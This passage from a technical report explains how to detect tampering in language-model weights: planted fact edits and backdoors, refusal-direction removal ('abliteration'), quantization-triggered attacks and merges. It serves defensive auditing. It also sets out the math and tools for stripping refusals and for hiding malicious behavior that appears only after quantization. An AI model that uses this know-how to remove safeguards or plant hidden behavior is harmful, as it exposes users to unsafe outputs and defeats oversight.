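Counting changed entries exposes the edit because only 0.00017% of the matrix differs from the base, whereas even the sparsest reinforcement-learning update described earlier changed about 4% of the weights. If the publisher has also fine-tuned the model, the count no longer helps, but the largest individual changes might. A change of 0.02 is 100 times a typical fine-tuning change of 0.0002. A profile should therefore record the largest single change in each matrix as well as the count and the singular values.

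Some changes are both sparse and rank-one. Replacing the output of one hidden unit changes a single column of the down projection, or 4,096 of its 58.7 million entries. The weight difference is the change in that column times a row vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Fine-tuning an edited model changes its weights again, so subtracting the base weights gives the sum of the edit and the fine-tuning change. Whether the edit still stands out depends on the size and form of the later training. The rough comparison below uses the edit of norm 3, which has a singular value of 3. The figures for full fine-tuning assume that the change is spread over about 345 directions, as Xie and Alanwar found in Llama-3.1-8B.

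| Later training of the edited matrix | Norm of its change | Its largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 1% relative change | 1.5 | At least 0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning, 10% relative change | 15 | At least 0.8 |
| Rank-16 LoRA, 1% relative change | 1.5 | At least 0.4 |
| Rank-16 LoRA, 10% relative change | 15 | At least 3.8 |

In both 1% cases the edit remains the largest direction, because no singular value can exceed the norm. After a 10% change from LoRA, the edit is no longer the largest and could be mistaken for one of the adapter's directions. If the edit came after the fine-tuning and the unedited fine-tune is public, the checker can avoid this problem by using the unedited fine-tune as the reference.

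An edit can stop working while its trace remains in the weights. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 configurations to measure how often edited models still gave the new answers after harmless fine-tuning. After 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2, LoRA training reduced the success rate from 93% to 50%. After 1,000 MEMIT changes to GPT-J, LoRA reduced it from 99% to 85%, while full fine-tuning hardly affected it. Backdoors may last longer than edited facts. Li and colleagues report that BadEdit's backdoors still worked after later fine-tuning, and they chose rare triggers partly because ordinary training data wouldn't overwrite them.

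Cheng and colleagues measured answers and activations rather than weight differences. They found that fine-tuning shifted activations much further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. This suggests that fine-tuning overwhelms an edit rather than subtracting it, in which case the original outer product should still be part of ΔW.

In one of their experiments, they made 1,000 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2 and then trained only the layers they hadn't edited. The edits' success rate fell from 100% to 60%, although the edited matrices hadn't changed. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found instead that training layers far from the edited one helps to preserve an edit. Whichever result is more typical, if later training didn't change an edited matrix, subtracting the base matrix from it still gives exactly the same ΔW, even if the model no longer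 gives the planted answer.

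## Refusal-direction removal and other disclosed low-rank changes

Many publishers make rank-one changes openly. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and other people publish versions that no longer refuse, usually labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories with modified safety training. Some of these models are ordinary fine-tunes, and others were made by editing the weights directly. The direct edits rely on a finding from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depended on one direction in the residual stream in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A rank-one change is therefore more likely to be a declared removal of refusals than a hidden edit like PoisonGPT.

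### The trace in the weights

Let r be a unit vector along the removed direction, and W a writer matrix of the reference. The edit replaces W with W − r rᵀW, so

ΔW = −r rᵀW

The row vector rᵀW gives the part of W's output that lies along r, and the edit subtracts that part. ΔW has rank one. Its only nonzero singular value is ‖rᵀW‖, and its left singular vector is r or −r, since flipping the signs of both singular vectors leaves their product unchanged.

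For the earlier reference matrix W, with rows (4, 2) and (1, 2), and r = (0.6, 0.8), rᵀW is (3.2, 2.8) and ΔW has rows (−1.92, −1.68) and (−2.56, −2.24). The edited matrix has rows (2.08, 0.32) and (−1.56, −0.24). Its outputs are all perpendicular to r, including (2.4, −1.8), the output for the input (1, 1).

The standard edit removes the same r from every writer matrix, so the left singular vectors of the weight changes agree across layers except for sign. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 64 writer matrices in its blocks, plus the token embedding, which sets the stream's starting value. A mixture of experts has far more because each expert has its own down projection. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) counts 12,479 writer matrices in GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with about 320 billion parameters.

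The size of the change is also predictable. If the entries of an m by n matrix behave like random numbers with standard deviation s, ‖rᵀW‖ is about s√n. Dividing by the Frobenius norm, s√(mn), gives a relative change of about 1/√m, which depends only on m, the width of the residual stream, and is 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions. In the down projection from the earlier examples, the change's singular value would be about 2.4.

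Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares ten declared refusal-removed versions of a Google model with the original. The model's stream has 3,840 dimensions, so the rule again predicts 1.6%. In the five versions whose changes were almost purely rank-one, the average relative change was between 1.1% and 3.5%. Seven of the ten versions show the range of patterns:

| Version | Tensors changed, of 666 | Layers | Average relative change | Squared change in the largest direction |
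|---|---|---|---|---|
| huihui | 12 | 6 | 2.2% | 100% |
| heretic | 16 | 16 | 3.5% | 97% |
| trevorjs | 66 | 33 | 1.7% | 100% |
| coder3101 | 86 | 43 | 1.9% | 58% |
| obliteratus | 144 | 21 | 2.6% | 19% |
| jwest33 | 329 | 48 | 0.9% | 94% |
| openyourmind | 620 | 48 | 0.8% | 60% |

The number of changed tensors is a poor guide to how often a modified model complies with harmful requests. The huihui version has 12 changed tensors and complied with 90% of 400 harmful requests, while the obliteratus version has 144 and complied with 61%.

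### How it differs from a fact edit

A ROME edit also has rank one, but it changes only one down projection, so counting the changed matrices usually distinguishes it from a removal. The count may not distinguish a removal limited to a few layers from a MEMIT edit, which also changes a few layers.

The row vector gives a sharper test because, in a removal, the left vector and the reference matrix determine it. The checker takes the leading singular vectors u and v of ΔW and computes the cosine between v and uᵀW, where W is the reference matrix. For a removal, the cosine is 1 or −1, apart from rounding. In a fact edit, v depends on the subject's key, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match uᵀW. Two unrelated random vectors with 14,336 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The test examines one matrix at a time, so it also works when a tool removes a different direction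 in each layer and the left vectors therefore differ.

### Scaled, norm-preserving and multi-direction variants

Some tools remove only a fraction λ of the direction, or a different fraction in each layer. ΔW is then −λ r rᵀW, with the same singular vectors and a smaller singular value. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, gives a formula that recovers the fraction from the suspect's matrix W′:

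λ = 1 − ⟨rᵀW′, rᵀW⟩ / ‖rᵀW‖²

If rᵀW is (3.2, 2.8) and rᵀW′ is (1.6, 1.4), then λ is 0.5. Hurtado sets negative values of λ to zero, but a checker should keep them, because a negative λ means that someone strengthened the direction.

Norm-preserving tools scale each row of the edited matrix back to its original length. In principle this makes ΔW full-rank, because every row gets its own factor, but in practice the factors are very close to 1. If r is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, each row loses about 0.012% of its length, so the correction is less than a hundredth of the size of the rank-one part. If r is concentrated in a few dimensions, the corresponding rows need larger corrections. The trevorjs version preserves row norms, and Abliterlitics still measured it as rank-one.

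Other tools remove several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, and parts of the refusal mechanism remained after ablation. If the columns of R are k removed directions, at right angles to one another, then

ΔW = −R RᵀW

and the rank is at most k. The left singular vectors may now differ between layers, because each matrix weights the k directions differently. They still span the same k-dimensional space, so the checker has to compare the spaces instead of the individual vectors.

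Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used direction-based methods with ranks from one to six, and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation with rank 50. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation fits a separate update to each matrix by optimization, so no formula connects the layers and the result resembles a merged LoRA adapter. The nominal rank can be misleading. In the table's heretic version, which Abliterlitics attributes to this method, one direction accounts for 97% of the squared change.

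### Protective edits and adapters

People also use low-rank changes to make models safer. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, store a steering vector in the weights to strengthen refusals. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the stream to shift a model's behavior. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, changes every writer matrix by

ΔW = α s w̄ᵀ

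where s is the safety direction, α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of W's rows. The change has rank one and the same left vector in every layer, just like refusal-direction removal. It raised the share of harmful requests refused from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat and from 79.5% to 92.7% in Llama 3.2 1B. A checker can tell it from a removal by the row vector, which is the plain average of W's rows instead of a sum weighted by the entries of r.

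Refusal aliases are a defense that a developer applies before releasing a model, to make the refusal direction harder to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the model's usual refusal signal with a random vector, the alias, and corrects the later reader matrices so that they respond to the alias instead. With one direction r and alias a, the change to a writer matrix is

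ΔW = (a − r) rᵀW = −r rᵀW + a rᵀW

So this defense contains the removal term. In Llama 3 8B, the alias is about 1.6 times as long as r, and the left vector of ΔW has a cosine of only about 0.53 with r. The corrections to the reader matrices have rank up to 8 in Llama and 16 in Gemma 2 9B. These corrections help identify the defense, because refusal-direction removal doesn't need to change reader matrices. Outsiders may never see the trace, because a developer who uses aliases has to keep the unprotected weights private.

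Low-rank changes most often come from merged LoRA adapters, and their direction and purpose depend on the training data. Abliterlitics examined two rank-2 adapters by one publisher. One made Gemma comply with most harmful requests. The other raised compliance on cybercrime requests from 7 to 24 out of 67 and kept most other refusals. Merging the adapters into bfloat16 weights produced relative changes of only 0.09% and 0.05%, and rounding accounted for 23% and 37% of the squared difference. Abliterlitics concludes that the merged files behave almost like the original model, so it tested the adapters separately.

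| Change | Matrices changed | Left vector | Row vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction removal | Writers, often in many layers | r | rᵀW |
| Rank-One Safety Injection | All writers | s | Average row of W |
| Refusal aliases, one direction | Writers and later readers | a − r | rᵀW, in the writers |
| ROME, one fact | One down projection | Missing output for the fact | Derived from the subject's key |
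| Merged LoRA | Those the publisher adapted | Set by training | Set by training |

Hurtado measured how well rank alone identifies uncensored models. Hurtado averaged the share of the squared change in the largest direction, σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), over the writer matrices in the middle third of the layers. A threshold of 0.5 caught 90% of 57 uncensored models but also flagged 22% of 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. The harmless group included no models with strengthened refusals, which would probably have raised the false-alarm rate. An uncensored model whose refusals Hurtado restored with a hardening method scored 1.0, the highest possible.

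Another of Hurtado's controls removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. This edit also scored 1.0, but the model gave no unsafe answers, whereas removing the refusal direction in the same way produced unsafe answers to 75% of the harmful prompts. The singular values were equally concentrated in both cases, so only the direction r could distinguish the harmful edit from the ineffective one.

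### Detecting the removal from activations

Messenger's scanner examines activations instead of weights. For each of three safety concepts, it runs 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. It then finds the direction that separates the model's activations on the two groups of prompts.

Tier 1 needs no reference model. It measures the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. A model passes above 3.5 and gets a warning between 2.0 and 3.5. Tier 2 compares the suspect model with a trusted baseline. It requires a cosine above 0.8 between the two models' directions and a separation within 20% of the baseline's.

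The separation was 3.33 in a refusal-removed version of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5.67 in the official model, and the lowest cosine in any layer was 0.30. Tier 1 issued a warning and Tier 2 failed the model. The 95% confidence interval for the separation ran from 1.8 to 5.3, so Tier 1 might have passed the model with a different set of prompts.

A refusal-removed version of Gemma 2 9B complied with all 20 harmful requests in a separate test, but Tier 1 passed it because its separation was 4.54, compared with 4.66 for the official model. Its uploader had used a different procedure because Gemma 2 normalizes the output of its writer matrices before adding it to the stream. The cosine with the official model's direction averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.70. Messenger counts this as a Tier 2 detection. However, at the layer the scanner selects, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had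 changed by about 15%. Both are within the limits, so Tier 2 catches this model only if it also compares other layers.

Both tiers missed DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B that complied with nearly every harmful request. Tier 1 gave its worst rating to the official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which complied with 95% of the requests although nobody had tampered with it. The rating was a fair measure of the model's safety training but would be misleading as evidence of tampering. Tier 1's thresholds classified 10 of 14 models correctly in cross-validation. In Hurtado's larger comparison, Tier 1 detected 35% of uncensored models and Tier 2 detected 42%.

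Hurtado's own activation measure projects the suspect's activations onto the reference's refusal direction and compares the gap between harmful and harmless prompts with the same gap in the reference. Combining this measure with the weight score caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models, with 5 false alarms among the 37 harmless ones. On model families left out of the calibration, the combination caught 90% with 11% false alarms.

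Reasoning models are harder to test this way. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the reasoning a model writes before its answer influences whether it refuses, so activations at the end of the prompt may not capture the whole decision. Hurtado reports that removing refusal from such models still leaves a low-rank weight change.

### Looking beneath a declared edit

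A publisher who labels a model uncensored hasn't deceived anyone about its refusals, even though the model is less safe. The ten refusal-removed Gemma versions complied with 46–90% of the harmful requests, compared with 21% for the original. But the publisher may not have disclosed every change. For example, someone could remove the refusal direction, announce it, and also plant a false fact in one of the edited matrices.

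In the example down projection, the removal has a singular value of 2.4 and the planted ROME edit has one of 3. If the two are roughly at right angles, the total relative change is about 2.5%, which is unremarkable for a declared removal. To find the second edit, the checker subtracts what the declaration explains and examines the remainder:

1. Compare every tensor that the declared method should leave alone, such as the reader matrices and norm gains. These should match the reference bit for bit.
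2. Estimate r from the left singular vectors of the other edited matrices, leaving out the one under test.
3. Compute λ for that matrix, and then the remainder, E = ΔW + λ r rᵀW.
4. Compare the singular values of E with those expected from rounding.

Deleting the largest rank-one piece of ΔW would discard most of the evidence of the planted edit and keep the declared removal, because the planted edit is the larger of the two. If the checker instead takes r from the other matrices, the remainder has a singular value of about 3, compared with about 0.006 from rounding alone. The order of the edits matters little, because a removal applied second takes away only the planted edit's component along r. These numbers come from the formulas, since neither Hurtado nor Abliterlitics tested a removal combined with a second edit.

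The test becomes weaker as the declared method allows a wider range of changes. If a publisher declares the removal of six directions and the checker has to estimate all six from the suspect weights, a planted direction repeated across many layers could pass as one of them. To subtract a merged adapter or an Arbitrary-Rank Ablation update, the checker needs the update as a separate file. The publisher of the openyourmind version discloses its purpose but not its method, so the checker has no predicted change to subtract from the 620 altered tensors.

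A small remainder also doesn't confirm that r is the refusal direction. The checker can compare r with the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the reference model. A poor match would be a reason to find out what else the edit removed.

Any unpublished fine-tuning between the reference and the declared edit would also end up in the remainder. Working without a reference is even less reliable. Zhong and Raghunathan's detector was perfect on all five backdoored models when they subtracted the base weights. When they decomposed the models' weights directly, it remained perfect on two but did no better than chance on one.

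An unexplained difference can have a harmless cause. The apostate version of Gemma was about 2 gigabytes larger than the original, and Abliterlitics traced the extra data to a second, byte-identical copy of a matrix that the model uses for both its input embedding and its output head. If the unexplained difference is a real weight change, its directions may indicate its purpose. Petrowitsch and colleagues, for example, rank the vocabulary by how strongly each token points into the directions that changed reader matrices have learned to respond to. This can place a trigger word at the top of the list.

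## Comparing quantized, converted and merged checkpoints with full-precision originals

Subtracting one 16-bit checkpoint from another is simple when both have the same tensor names and shapes. But people often download a 4-bit GGUF file made by a stranger, or a merge of several fine-tunes. The checker then has to account for the format change, rounding and merging before treating a difference from the original as evidence of tampering.

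### Undoing the conversion

Conversion to GGUF renames the tensors. For example, the first down projection of a Llama model is model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight in a Hugging Face checkpoint and blk.0.ffn_down.weight in a GGUF file. The converter also rearranges some weights to suit llama.cpp's conventions. Hugging Face (2024) publishes a loader that reverses these changes, so its code is a convenient guide to what a checker has to undo:

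| Model family | What the converter does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reorders the query and key rows within each attention head | Restore the old order |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Nemotron | Adds 1 to every norm gain | Subtract 1 |
| GPT-2 | Transposes the attention and MLP matrices | Transpose them back |
| Qwen mixtures of experts | Stacks a layer's experts in one tensor | Match them expert by expert |
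| Mamba | Replaces some values w with −eʷ | Take the logarithm of the negated value |

Llama models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key entries. Hugging Face's version pairs each row in the first half of a head with the corresponding row in the second half, while llama.cpp pairs neighboring rows. So in a head with eight rows, llama.cpp's converter reorders the rows from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 to 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 8. Code quoted in the forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk* shows that a Hugging Face script had earlier made the opposite change to Meta's files.

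Each attention head in Llama 3 has 128 rows, and the reordering moves all but the first and last. If the checker doesn't undo it, the query matrix of a genuine copy will have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the original, as if the two models were unrelated.

Conversion mistakes can also break a model that nobody has tampered with. llama.cpp's conversion routine for models already stored in the 4-bit format NVFP4 used to skip the reordering. According to llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, the fix lowered TinyLlama-1.1B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 4,419 to 43.9, close to the 16-bit version's 44.0. kitaekatt (2026) traced gibberish from Gemma 2 files to a program that didn't subtract 1 from the norm gains.

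### Block quantization

Most formats divide a matrix into small blocks of weights and store one scale for each block. *HBQ* (2026) gives the general form. A weight x in a block with scale s becomes the code

q = Q(x/s)

where Q rounds to the nearest value that the format allows. The restored weight is s·q. If the allowed values are whole numbers, neighboring restored weights are s apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most s/2. The error can be larger only if the weight lies outside the range of the codes.

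llama.cpp's Q4_K format adds an offset, so that the codes can cover a range that isn't centered on zero. The documentation of oxillama-quant, a separate implementation of the format, gives the formula as

w = d · scale · q − dmin · min

The code q is a whole number from 0 to 15. Each block of 32 weights has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit min, and each group of eight blocks shares d and dmin. A group's 256 weights take up 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

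Suppose a block's step, d · scale, is 0.006 and its offset, dmin · min, is 0.042. The codes then cover values from −0.042 to 0.048. For a weight of 0.0135, (0.0135 + 0.042)/0.006 is 9.25, which rounds to the code 9. The restored weight is 0.012, so the error is 0.0015, within the bound of 0.003.

*Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that llama.cpp's data layouts have little formal documentation, so it is safest to restore the weights with llama.cpp's own code. The checker also has to read each tensor's format separately. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) explains that the letters S, M and L at the end of a format's name indicate how many layers use more bits than the name suggests.

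Bin Adil and Aamir tested this kind of comparison on a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1. After modelDNA restored the sampled weights and undid the reordering, their cosine similarity with the 16-bit parent was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. If the rounding error is at right angles to the original weights, 0.998 means a relative change of about 6%.

The result confirms the parent but is much less useful for detecting tampering. At four bits or fewer, a light fine-tune scores in the same range as a plain quantized copy. The tool therefore labels such a copy a fine-tune, with a note that it may be only a quantized version of the parent. To distinguish the two, the checker has to examine the rounding.

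### Repeating the quantization

The strictest test of a quantized copy is to make it again:

1. Convert the trusted reference to the suspect's file format.
2. Quantize it with the same version of the tool, the same format and the same options.
3. Compare the stored bits of each tensor.

If every tensor matches, the suspect checkpoint's weights are the reference weights after rounding, with no other changes. The chat template and other settings need a separate check.

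The exact tool matters because programs can choose the scales and offsets for Q4_K and other K-quants slightly differently. According to Egashira and colleagues, llama.cpp tries several slightly different scales for each block of weights instead of simply taking the scale from the largest weight. It rounds the block with each scale and uses regression to find the scale and offset with the smallest weighted error. According to its documentation, rlx produces output byte-identical to llama.cpp's for older formats such as Q4_0 and Q8_0, but not for K-quants, where it uses a simpler search.

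The quantized file also depends on the options the publisher used. Debian's manual page for llama-quantize, llama.cpp's quantizing program, lists options that remove whole layers or override the model's metadata. The publisher may also have used an importance matrix, which scores each column of a weight matrix. ggml, the library llama.cpp is built on, requires an importance matrix for its IQ formats and accepts one for K-quants. The scores come from running the model on calibration text, so without the publisher's matrix or text, a checker probably can't reproduce the file exactly.

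The pattern of mismatches can still help distinguish an edit from a different importance matrix. A different importance matrix should affect most of the quantized tensors, whereas an edit to one down projection affects only that tensor. Suppose someone applies the earlier ROME edit, which changes each weight by about 0.0003 on average, and then quantizes the matrix with a step of 0.006. A weight gets a different code only if the edit pushes it across the boundary between two codes, and the probability of this is the size of the change divided by the step. Roughly 5% of the codes, or nearly 3 million, would therefore differ from those in the repeated version. If every other tensor matches bit for bit, the edited matrix is easy to identify.

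### Testing the remainder for structure

Quantization with GPTQ or AWQ, two widely used methods, often can't be repeated exactly because both rely on calibration text. Different calibration text leads to different codes, even if the original weights are the same. GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. AWQ scales up the columns that matter most before rounding them, and scales down their inputs to match.

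In such cases the checker can restore the weights, subtract the reference and test whether the difference looks like rounding noise. For AWQ, the checker has to undo the scaling first.

In the example down projection, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest and highest weights in a block of 32 typically differ by about 0.083. The 16 codes divide this range into 15 steps of nearly 0.006 each. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.003 and 0.003, their standard deviation is 0.006/√12, or about 0.0017.

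The typical rounding error in a weight is more than four times the typical change from the ROME edit. The rounding error has a Frobenius norm of about 13, compared with 3 for the edit. The relative change is 8.7% without the edit and 8.9% with it, so the checker can't detect the edit from this number alone.

The singular values are much more informative. If the rounding errors are independent, the largest singular value of the noise is about 0.0017 × 184, or 0.3. The edit's singular value is 3, roughly ten times as large, so the edit is still clearly visible.

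An edit can survive rounding steps 15 times its size. The original weights lie at scattered positions between the codes, so a small edit makes a few of them move by a full step and leaves the rest where they were. On average, the movement equals the edit. But if the weights already sit exactly on the codes, as they do in a model restored from 4 bits, making the same edit and quantizing again with the same scales returns nearly every weight to its old code, and the edit is lost.

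In the 4-bit example, the earlier threshold for a rank-one change to stand out from noise, s(mn)^¼, is 0.15, a relative change of only 0.1%. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved this threshold for independent normal errors. The table gives rough values for the same matrix in three llama.cpp formats:

| Format | Typical step | Noise per weight | Largest singular value of the noise | Weakest visible rank-one edit |
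|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0, 8 bits | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Q4_K, 4 bits | 0.006 | 0.0017 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Q2_K, 2 bits | 0.024 | 0.007 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An edit just above the limit is hard to use as evidence. In the 4-bit case, an edit with a singular value of 0.2 raises the largest singular value only from 0.32 to 0.33. By Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas, the left singular vector the checker recovers would have a cosine similarity of only 0.72 with the true one. For the edit of strength 3, the cosine similarity is above 0.99, so the checker could then study what the edit does.

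Quantization hides diffuse training better than a concentrated edit. A full fine-tune with a relative change of 1%, spread over 345 directions, may have no singular value above 0.08. In the 4-bit copy, it could be indistinguishable from quantization noise, while the ROME edit, which is only twice as large overall, would remain obvious. A few large changes to individual weights would also stand out if the tool had simply rounded each weight to the nearest code, because a change of 0.02 is far outside the error bound of 0.003.

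### How independent rounding errors are

These estimates assume that the rounding errors of different weights are nearly independent. *Preserve-Then-Quantize* (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a method for reducing quantization error. It describes the error as dense and high-rank, and uses a matrix of independent uniform random numbers to predict the distribution of its singular values. The prediction was good enough to choose settings that improved the quantized models. However, it concerns the broad shape of the distribution, while a search for edits depends on the largest singular value.

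The assumption can fail because the weights in a block share a scale, so one unusually large weight gives the whole block a larger step and more noise. If such weights are concentrated in a few rows, the noise will have a larger leading singular value than the formula predicts. The assumption can also fail with GPTQ, whose adjustments make later errors depend on earlier ones.

To look for edits, the checker should decompose the error in the weights themselves rather than the error multiplied by the layer's activations, because ordinary rounding is closer to noise in the weight error. *ASER* (2024) examined the rounding error in one layer of LLaMA3-8B and found a few large singular values after multiplying the error by the activations. The weight error alone showed less of this structure.

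Instead of relying on the formula, it is safer to quantize the trusted reference with the same method, using any reasonable calibration text, and measure the singular values of its rounding error. The quantized weights won't match the suspect's bit for bit, but the largest singular value of the error should be similar in each matrix. If the suspect's value is ten times as large in one matrix and similar in all the others, rounding is unlikely to explain the difference.

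### Behavior that appears only after quantization

A quantized copy can exactly match the result of quantizing the full-precision model again and still be malicious. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) shows that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it.

This is possible because many different weights round to the same code. In the 4-bit example, rounding causes a relative change of almost 9%, which is larger than the change from many fine-tunes. Two models that behave differently can therefore have the same quantized version. An attacker can train a malicious model, then remove the bad behavior from the full-precision weights while keeping them within the ranges that round to the same codes as the malicious model's weights.

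The first attacks worked on simple formats whose rounding ranges an attacker can calculate exactly. Egashira and colleagues (2025) extended them to nine K-quant formats, using three language models. The quantized and full-precision versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 points for inserting chosen content into answers, and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests. *AGENTQ* (2026) applies the idea to models that act as agents and use tools.

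The person who quantizes the model may be honest. In Egashira and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes only the full-precision model, and volunteers quantize it and upload the results. Repeating the quantization would only confirm that the volunteers did it correctly, and testing the full-precision model's answers would not reveal the attack either.

The checker therefore has to examine both versions, comparing the full-precision suspect with its base and the quantized suspect with a copy of that base quantized the same way. If the full-precision model is bit-for-bit identical to a trusted developer's release, nobody else can have prepared it for this attack. An attacker would more likely present the prepared model as a fine-tune.

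In principle, the rounding error of a prepared model could also be suspicious. Rounding undoes the training that hid the bad behavior, and if that training was concentrated in a few directions, the error might have larger singular values than ordinary rounding noise. This follows from how the attack works, but it would need testing on real attacks before anyone relied on it.

Precision also matters when comparing outputs. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that a test wrongly flagged honest 4-bit models when its reference was full-precision, but not when the reference matched their precision.

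### Merges as weighted sums

A merge should differ from a weighted sum of its parents only by rounding. In task arithmetic, with two parents, the formula from the first section can be rearranged as

W = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)B + λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂

so the mixing weights add up to one once the base B is included. Other methods come close to this form. Slerp interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, but parents with a common base are usually so similar that the two hardly differ. DARE randomly drops some entries of each parent's update (its difference from the base) and scales up the rest, so its result is a weighted sum only on average. TIES, which resolves conflicts between the signs of the updates, is also only approximately linear.

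If the merge configuration and all the parent models are public, the checker can rerun the merge and compare the result with the downloaded checkpoint bit for bit. If the configuration is missing or doubtful, the checker can estimate the mixing weights by least squares, which finds the combination of parents closest to the downloaded checkpoint.

Estimating the mixing weights by fitting a merged checkpoint directly to its parents is unreliable because the parents, as vectors, are nearly parallel. If two fine-tunes each change the base by 1% of its norm, and the changes are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two models is 0.9999. A small relative error in the data can then become about 140 times as large in the mixing weights. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a fit of this kind returned noise.

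Requiring the mixing weights to sum to one solves the problem. The base's share is then fixed by the others, and the equation becomes

W − B = α₁(W₁ − B) + α₂(W₂ − B)

Subtracting the base cancels the part that all the models share and leaves only the updates. Because these are nearly at right angles, each mixing weight has a distinct effect, and the 140-fold amplification disappears. For example, let the base be (10, 10), the parents (11, 10) and (10, 11), and the merge (10.6, 10.3). Subtracting the base gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the parents and (0.6, 0.3) for the merge. The mixing weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the base.

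If two parents have similar updates, perhaps because they trained on overlapping data, the fit can't reliably estimate how much each one contributed. modelDNA gives a warning when the correlation between two updates is above 0.95.

### Recovering published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested this fit on merges with published settings. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that change from layer to layer, with opposite patterns for attention and the MLPs. For attention, the recovered proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones, and the largest error was 0.048. For the MLPs, the correlation was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents were almost identical and the proportions made hardly any difference.

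The second merge, Monarch-7B, used DARE and TIES on three parents:

| Parent | Published mixing weight | Recovered mixing weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

No recovered weight was off by more than 0.011, even though two of the parents had updates with a correlation of 0.987.

Least squares returns some combination of parents for any suspect model, so the mixing weights alone don't show that it is a merge. modelDNA therefore measures how much of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it uses the whole mixture. This gain is close to 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge with later fine-tuning, and about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune of the same base. The tool classifies a model as a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

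Geometry explains why an unrelated mixture can appear to help this much. If three fine-tunes of one base have updates of length 1 at right angles to each other, the squared distance from the first to either of the others is 2, but to their midpoint it is only 1.5. Mixing those two therefore removes 25% of the squared error, although neither contributed to the first model.

The threshold can make the tool label a correct result ambiguous. The tool found the right proportions for Monarch, but the gain was only 0.219, compared with 0.78 for NeuralPipe, because DARE's random deletions added noise about as large as the updates themselves. For someone checking a published recipe, the close agreement between the stated and recovered weights is better evidence than the gain.

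The checker can also apply the fit to a quantized merge after restoring its weights. In the 4-bit example, independent rounding noise would shift each mixing weight by only about 0.001 if the parents' updates had a relative change of 1%.

### Undeclared edits and missing parents

To look for an edit, the checker subtracts the fitted mixture from the suspect matrix W′:

E = W′ − (α₀B + α₁W₁ + α₂W₂)

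This requires complete matrices instead of modelDNA's samples. For an exact merge in bfloat16, E should contain little besides rounding error, whose largest singular value is about 0.006 in the example matrix. If someone added the ROME edit after merging, E would also contain a rank-one piece of strength 3.

Small errors in the mixing weights don't hide such an edit. If one weight is too high by 0.011 and another too low by the same amount, about 1% of the difference between those two parents remains in E. Even if each parent's update has a norm of 15 (10% of the base's norm), that remainder has a norm of only about 0.2. The edit hardly affects the fit because it is almost at right angles to the parents' updates.

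A missing parent causes much more trouble. If the publisher omits a fine-tune with a mixing weight of 0.3 and a rank-16 LoRA update of norm 15, it leaves a change of norm 4.5 in E, with a largest singular value of at least 1.1. This is close enough to the edit's strength that the checker could mistake one for the other, or overlook an edit among the missing parent's directions. An omitted parent usually leaves a remainder in many matrices, while a ROME edit affects only one, but this difference doesn't help if the parent was trained in only a few matrices.

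The fitted proportions can't be trusted in this situation either. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. When Bin Adil and Aamir included Monarch among the candidates, the fit correctly gave it a weight of 1.000. When they supplied older ancestors instead, one of them received a weight of 0.44. The gain was too low for the tool to classify the model as a merge, but a reader looking only at the proportions could have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

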